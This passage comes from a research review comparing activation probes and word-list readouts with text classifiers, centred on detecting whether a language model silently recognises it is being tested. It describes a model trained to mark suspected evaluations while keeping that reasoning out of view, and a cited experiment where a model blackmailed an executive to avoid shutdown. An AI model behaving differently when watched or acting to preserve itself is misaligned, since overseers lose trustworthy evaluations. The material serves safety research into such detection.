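The gap at the top is small partly because a language model wrote the benchmark's positive passages to include the concept, so their vocabulary often gives it away. How much activations add depends on how closely the concept is tied to particular words. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic text and jailbreak attempts with a text classifier that uses only words and word pairs. On sentiment, that classifier did much worse than a probe, because phrases like "not bad" are praise despite containing a negative word. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trains probes to recognise which capabilities a request calls for, and tests them on ordinary requests and on 220 with deliberately misleading wording.

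| Task | Measure | Best text-only word classifier | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 concepts, *AxBench* | AUC | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* | AUC | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary requests, *Structured but Silent* (Llama 3.1 8B) | Accuracy | 86.0% | 94.0% |
| Misleading requests, *Structured but Silent* (Llama 3.1 8B) | Accuracy | 38.6% | 60.5% |

The probe loses a third of its accuracy on misleading requests, so it probably relied partly on wording too. But its lead over the text classifiers grows from 8 points to 22. Test cases with misleading wording are therefore much better than ordinary ones at showing what activations add.

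Results in other papers vary. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that a classifier based on word statistics did significantly worse than the paper's best probe. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a text classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the probes for Gemma-3-12B and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B. *False Sense of Security* (2025) concludes that probes for malicious requests mostly learn trigger words and instruction-like phrasing.

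A detector can look good only because it was compared with a weak text classifier, so it is worth trying several classifiers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses four kinds of input to detect unsafe prompts: single words, single words plus adjacent word pairs, runs of three to five characters, and prompt length. The character runs did best, so single words alone would have been too easy to beat. Short cues are also worth testing, because on one benchmark in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the first word of the prompt predicted the label with an AUC of 0.973.

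The text classifier should also get all the available labels. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the text classifier for toxicity had an AUC of 0.84 with 500 labels and 0.90 with about 5,000.

Both methods should have access to the same text. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision to intervene did only modestly better than a text classifier before the model reasoned, but much better afterwards. The paper takes this as evidence that the decision takes shape during the reasoning. But the text classifier had only the prompt, while the later activations also reflected the written reasoning. A classifier also trained on the reasoning might close part of the gap. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by cutting the text off at the character where it takes the activation. It counts activations as better only if they beat both of its main text predictors after correction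 for multiple tests.

If a text classifier performs as well as the activation detector, it can find the concept in similar text with fewer resources, though the activations may still contain the concept. The case for reading activations is strongest when the label concerns something the model hasn't written, such as a secret word.

### Separate data and interventions

A term list needs separate data for choosing the words, setting the threshold, and running the final test. Abdelwahab and colleagues used a similar split for their probes, with 70% of the examples for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. *Why2Speak* chooses the layer by nested cross-validation, using only the training data from each round of testing.

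Saad and Ting chose 34 words using papers from 2023 and 2024, fixed the list, and measured the words' frequency again in papers from 2025 and 2026. Thirty-two of the words were still more than 20% above their expected frequency, while the neutral words stayed within 8% of theirs.

Even so, a word list can become less useful over time. "Delve" peaked in 2024 and then fell back towards its old frequency. In 2023, assisted papers used the favoured words in the original 38-word list 3.5 times as often as other papers did, but by 2026 the ratio was 1.5. Saad and Ting attribute the drop to authors adapting. A list for reading activations could also become less useful when developers retrain the model, so it needs to be tested again on each new version.

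The final step is to intervene on the model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) cautions that J-lens readouts are descriptive and aren't evidence that the model uses the information. *AxBench* shows that a method can detect concepts well but steer the model poorly. The difference of means and the linear probe were almost equally good detectors, but they scored 0.239 and 0.098 on a steering scale from 0 to 2, while prompting scored 0.894. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the benchmark's poor result for SAEs, but only for steering.

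Interventions need controls as well. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the sport represented in a model's activations, they used only replacements that weren't already among its ten most likely answers, so the model couldn't have been about to name the new sport anyway. In another test, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the J-lens direction for "lightning" while it read the prompt. The model named lightning when it reported the thought, and not earlier in its reply. This is better evidence than if it had just started saying "lightning", because the direction affected the reply only where the concept was relevant.

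A useful test of a wider detector compares the effects of changing the directions for all the listed words, changing only the name's direction, and changing random directions by the same amount. If changing the directions for the full list has no more effect than changing the name's alone, the extra words may be good signs of the concept without being part of what the model uses. Finding no effect is weak evidence in either case, since the flag experiments showed that a model can have the same information in another form.

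### Searching for Locke without his words

*Matching Meaning at Scale* (Wu, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) compares wide and narrow matching in eighteenth-century books rather than activations, but it raises many of the same problems. The study searched more than 32 million scanned pages for the influence of the philosopher John Locke. Its lexical search finds passages that repeat Locke almost word for word, with some tolerance for old spellings and scanning errors. Its semantic search turns each stretch of 100 tokens into a vector and ranks the stretches by similarity to a quotation from Locke.

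The semantic search found 95.5% of what the lexical search found, plus many additional passages. Five experts sorted samples of the additional passages into paraphrases, passages that engage with Locke's idea in other words, passages that only share his topic, and unrelated passages. They also judged all of the top 200 hits for each of two quotations. Of these 400, 313 paraphrased Locke or engaged with his idea, compared with 22 verbatim matches from the lexical search.

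That is a large gain, but the two searches weren't compared at equal false-alarm rates. The other 87 semantic hits were not clear uses of Locke, and a looser lexical search that accepted as many errors might have found more than 22. Wu and colleagues chose these two quotations partly because early samples looked promising. In a broader sample of 1,000 hits for 20 quotations, taken from much further down the rankings as well as the top, only 13.7% were genuine. A single expert judged each hit, typically in about 19 seconds, so the labels probably contain some errors.

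No single similarity threshold worked, because genuine and merely topical passages had overlapping scores and a threshold that suited one quotation didn't suit another. A soft score for readouts may likewise need a separate threshold for each concept.

The semantic search found matches across languages. French passages made up 3.3% of the collection but 9.5% of the passages that engaged with Locke's ideas in different wording. Latin made up a similar share of the collection but produced no genuine matches in the sample, because the embedding model doesn't support Latin.

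The search also still depended partly on shared vocabulary. Wu and colleagues measured word overlap as the number of distinct words a passage shared with the quotation, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Among genuine English matches, overlap averaged 0.030 for those near the top of the ranking and 0.009 for those near the bottom. For unrelated passages near the top, it averaged 0.017. So an unrelated passage with a few of Locke's words could outrank a genuine one with almost none. The low-ranked group had only ten genuine matches, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a wider search is supposed to add matches like these, which share few words with the query, so a test should report recall separately for cases that share none.

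## A worked comparison on whether a model knows it is being tested

Developers test language models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them, but the results can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A detector for the concept *being tested* would help developers interpret the results. The concept has no single obvious name, since a model could represent it as "test", "exam", "benchmark", "fake" or "simulation". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple, Puerto and Abdelnabi, 2026) compares a long list of such words with a short one on the same activations.

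### Why the concept is hard to label

Most developers have a judge read the model's written reasoning and flag any mention of a test. This misses a model that recognises the test without writing about it. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute, which asked two versions of Claude Opus after an interaction whether they had been in an evaluation. Version 4.5 detected evaluations 12.5% of the time and version 4.6 detected them 45.5% of the time. But version 4.6 mentioned being evaluated unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for version 4.5.

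Asking the model doesn't provide a label for the original interaction either, because the question may be what makes it consider the possibility.

Another option is to label prompts by their source. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 200 evaluation prompts and 200 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Its linear probes had an AUC above 0.7 in every model tested. However, this shows only that activations differ between the two sources. Some WildChat users try jailbreaks, which a model could easily take for a test, and a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request.

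### Training a model to mark evaluations

Donnelly and colleagues instead trained a model to provide the label itself:

1. GPT-4.1 wrote 164,470 documents about a fictional company whose X100 models add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on these documents.
2. The model learned to add the marker, but it also reasoned at length about whether to do so. In tests on eight datasets, § appeared in the reasoning 56% of the time. The researchers had another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, edit such passages out of a large set of answers.
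3. They trained the model on the edited answers, then trained it to prefer them to the originals. The examples kept the marker in the visible answer for benchmark questions and left it out for WildChat.

Afterwards, § appeared in the reasoning only 0.5% of the time. A judge found that the share of reasoning that attributed a testing purpose to the user fell from 8.8% in the original Qwen model to 0.3%, and the share that described the question as test-like fell from 10.1% to 3.4%.

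The researchers varied the system prompt to check that the marker tracks evaluation. They always told the model that it was an X100 model, and in some runs they also told it whether an evaluation was taking place. The table shows how often the marker appeared.

| Prompts | Nothing said about evaluation | "You are currently undergoing capability evaluation" | "You are not currently being evaluated" |
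|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks with tools) | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

The last column is the best evidence that the marker depends on more than the format of the question. The increase in the middle column is less convincing because some training examples contained the same statement. On AgentHarm, the marker hardly appeared even when the model had been told about the evaluation, so its absence there doesn't mean the model thought the task was real.

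The marker mostly tracks test-like questions. It appeared on 72.4% of the prompts where the original Qwen model remarked that the question looked like a test, and on 16.5% of the others. But it appeared on 10.6% of the prompts where the original model suspected that the user was testing it, compared with 23.7% of the others. Those suspicions arose mainly on safety benchmarks, where evaluation awareness probably matters most. A detector that predicted the marker perfectly could still miss a model that suspects a safety test.

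Montoya, Haskins and Adams used a different behaviour as the label in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). They trained models to write Python type hints more often in contexts that look like evaluations. When they resampled the reasoning until no detected mention of evaluation remained, their main model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in evaluations than in deployment. The gap was 65 points in a smaller Qwen model. Type hints only appear in code, whereas Donnelly and colleagues could use § with any kind of question.

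### Anthropic's two-word readout

The short list comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues used it to ask whether the J-lens could measure evaluation awareness at all. Their score is

$$A = \operatorname*{mean}_{\ell} \left[ \frac{1}{2} \sum_{t \in W} \log p_\ell(t) - \frac{1}{100} \sum_{c \in C} \log p_\ell(c) \right]$$

Here $W$ contains "fictional" and "simulation", $C$ contains 100 unrelated control words such as "recipe" and "guitar", and $p_\ell(t)$ is the probability the J-lens gives token $t$ at layer $\ell$. Subtracting the term for the control words removes shifts that affect ordinary words in general.

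The first comparison was between the two-word score and a natural language autoencoder. In automated audits of Claude Opus 4.6, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated unspoken awareness of being tested at 198 of about 94,000 positions. The two-word score separated these from a sample of 594 other positions with an AUC of 0.853. The two readouts agree, but both could be wrong, since the autoencoder's descriptions can contain invented claims.

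An AUC of 0.853 is also too low for finding such rare cases. A detector with that AUC might catch three quarters of the flagged positions while firing on a quarter of the rest. Across all 94,000 positions, fewer than one in a hundred of its detections would be correct.

The other checks used averages over many transcripts:

- Steering the model towards *test* raised the score on all six sets of evaluations tried, and steering it towards *ordinary conversation* lowered it.
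- Rewriting evaluation prompts to look like real use lowered the score on all eleven sets tried. The drop was statistically significant on eight.
- Of 16 sets of evaluations, 12 scored higher on average than internal coding sessions, but only 10 scored higher than internal chat conversations.

These are reasonable tests of whether the score is related to evaluation awareness. They don't show that the score can classify a single prompt, because averaging removes much of the noise a detector has to handle. Gurnee and colleagues presented the score as a proof of concept. They expected a larger set of words to work better, with a language model filtering out false matches, such as "fictional" in a conversation about novels.

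The researchers had already used a longer list for an intervention. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The researchers collected 28 tokens from the J-lens readouts, including "fake", "scenario", "mock" and pieces such as "hypoth", then removed their directions from the activations. The model's explicit remarks that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. So the directions for these words affect the model's behavior. But the researchers collected the tokens from the same six prompts they used for the intervention, so the result doesn't show how well the list would detect evaluation awareness on other prompts.

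### The longer lists

Donnelly and colleagues recreated the two-word readout for Qwen and added their own lists. Three minimal lists contain one, two or three forms of "evaluation", which differ only in whether they have a leading space or a capital letter. Each list has a counterpart made from "deployment".

The long list has 46 words. Most are about testing and grading, like "test", "exam", "benchmark", "graded", "score" and "audit". Others suggest an artificial situation, such as "simulated", "hypothetical" and "fake". A few, including "boundary" and "placeholder", are harder to explain. The matching deployment list has 23 words, such as "user", "customer", "real", "live" and "help".

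They scored lists alone, after subtracting the control words, and as evaluation minus deployment. This gave 22 readouts. The one that did best subtracts the long deployment list from the long evaluation list:

$$S = \operatorname*{mean}_{24 \le \ell \le 58} \left[ \log \sum_{t \in E} p_\ell(t) - \log \sum_{t \in D} p_\ell(t) \right]$$

$E$ is the list of evaluation words and $D$ is the list of deployment words. If the evaluation words together have twice the probability of the deployment words at every layer, $S$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The researchers took the range of layers from Gurnee and colleagues' work instead of fitting it to their own labels.

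### Results just before the reasoning starts

They read activations at 11 positions and tested how well each readout predicted the marker in the final answer. Most methods did best at the last token before the reasoning begins. The main comparison uses four datasets. EvalAwareBench contains harmful requests with optional cues that suggest an evaluation, and Triggers contains harmful tasks edited to hint at one. The table gives AUCs.

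| Dataset | Two words minus controls | Long list minus deployment list | Best probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The long list beats the two words on every dataset, and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap on the first three. It also has the highest median of the four methods. But the median of four datasets is the average of the middle two scores, so it doesn't reflect the result on Triggers, where no method did clearly better than guessing.

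The best probe is the difference between mean activations just before the original Qwen model wrote that it might be facing a test and mean activations before similar sentences that didn't mention one. Its median score is 0.661. Donnelly and colleagues gave 12 unrelated directions the same choice of layers and took the 95th percentile of their scores on each of the four datasets. The median of those percentiles was higher, at 0.692. This comparison is demanding, because a different unrelated direction can do well on each dataset, but it suggests that a direction unrelated to evaluation can score about as well as the probe.

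Another probe, built from 16 pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", worked much better for steering than for detection. Steering one way along its direction raised the marker rate on WildChat from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.9%. As a detector on WildChat, the probe had an AUC of 0.477, slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance. A direction can evidently influence the marker even if it doesn't predict which prompts will produce it.

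The oracle's figure is for the best way of asking it whether the model believed it was in deployment or evaluation. The original Qwen model, answering from the same activations without the oracle training, reached a median of 0.580 with its best version, so the training added little.

### How much of the gain comes from having more words?

The long list and the two-word list differ in several ways at once. One score subtracts words like "guitar", while the other subtracts words like "customer", which may be a better contrast for evaluation. The long list also omits both words in the short one, "fictional" and "simulation".

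The meaning of the words may matter more than their number. The marker mostly tracks exam-like questions, so words such as "exam" and "score" should predict it better than "fictional", which suits an invented blackmail plot but not an exam question. A list of two well-chosen words might do nearly as well as the 46.

Comparing "evaluation" minus "deployment" with the long version of the same difference would largely isolate the effect of breadth. Both readouts are among the 22. The paper's tables omit scores for the minimal lists, although none of them had a higher median than the long list at this position. Reporting a score for the long evaluation list minus the ordinary control words would similarly show how much the deployment words contribute.

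Donnelly and colleagues also used the same labels to choose the best of the 22 readouts and to score it, whereas Anthropic had fixed the two words in advance. That choice alone probably doesn't explain the gaps on WildChat and BBH, which are large. But the long list did less well on three datasets that they didn't use to choose it: MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that test for common misconceptions) and IFEval (a test of following instructions). Under other system prompts, its AUC on these ranged from 0.49 to 0.59. The two words scored between 0.35 and 0.56, and did slightly better than the long list on MMLU.

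The BBH scores are hard to interpret because the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.973. At the first token of the user's message, the model has processed only that word, so each readout gives one score to prompts that begin with "Answer" and another to those that begin with "Make". The AUC is near 1 or near 0 depending on which score is higher. It was 0.975 for the long list and 0.022 for the two words, which is almost perfect separation in the wrong direction. By the end of the prompt the activations contain much more, but the first word could still affect the scores. Without BBH, the median is 0.657 for the long list and 0.519 for the two words, so the long list keeps most of its lead.

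A comparison with a classifier that uses only the prompt could show whether the same problem affects the other datasets. For example, a WildChat user might paste in an exam question that contains words from the long list, and the J-lens often picks up words that a prompt merely mentions. The paper reports such a comparison only for BBH's first word.

### What happens at other positions

The long list's advantage also depends on where the researchers read the activations.

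| Position | WildChat, two words | WildChat, long list | EvalAwareBench, two words | EvalAwareBench, long list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the user's message | 0.558 | 0.678 | 0.658 | 0.504 |
| Just before the reasoning | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Start of the reasoning | 0.402 | 0.678 | 0.606 | 0.702 |
| Halfway through the reasoning | 0.493 | 0.477 | 0.668 | 0.525 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.400 | 0.655 | 0.414 | 0.492 |

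On EvalAwareBench, the two-word list did better than the long list at seven of the 11 positions. Reading the end of the user's message instead of the next few tokens would have suggested that the two-word list was better for this dataset. On WildChat, the long list's performance fell to about chance in the middle of the reasoning and partly recovered at the end.

A model that scores low halfway through its reasoning may still have the information, because it can look back at earlier positions when it writes the answer and doesn't need to represent the evaluation at every token. The researchers read single tokens at fixed fractions of the reasoning, and these could easily fall in the middle of a calculation. They didn't test the highest score over the whole passage, which might catch a brief signal.

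### Why the authors call none of the methods reliable

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably predicts the marker. They consider this an easy setting in several ways, because the model responds to conspicuous cues and the marker gives it a way to express its awareness. They caution that they trained only one such model, with one recipe.

The methods may not account for all of the errors. The researchers built all the readouts on the original Qwen model, so that none could learn what § meant, and then applied them to the trained model. If training changed how the model represents evaluation, the old J-lens would be less accurate. Refitting it on the trained model with ordinary text would test this without using the marker labels.

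Some of the labels may also be random. The researchers sampled eight answers to each of 200 prompts per dataset. On BBH, the overall marker rate had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points between samples. The standard deviation would be about 3.4 points if every prompt had the same 63% chance of producing the marker, so most BBH prompts probably get the same label nearly every time. On EvalAwareBench, it was 1.9 points, close to the 2.3 expected if every prompt had the same 12% chance. Eight samples give only a rough estimate, but many of the EvalAwareBench labels may be random, and no readout taken before the reasoning could predict those. Labelling each prompt by how often the marker appears over many answers would show how accurate a readout could be.
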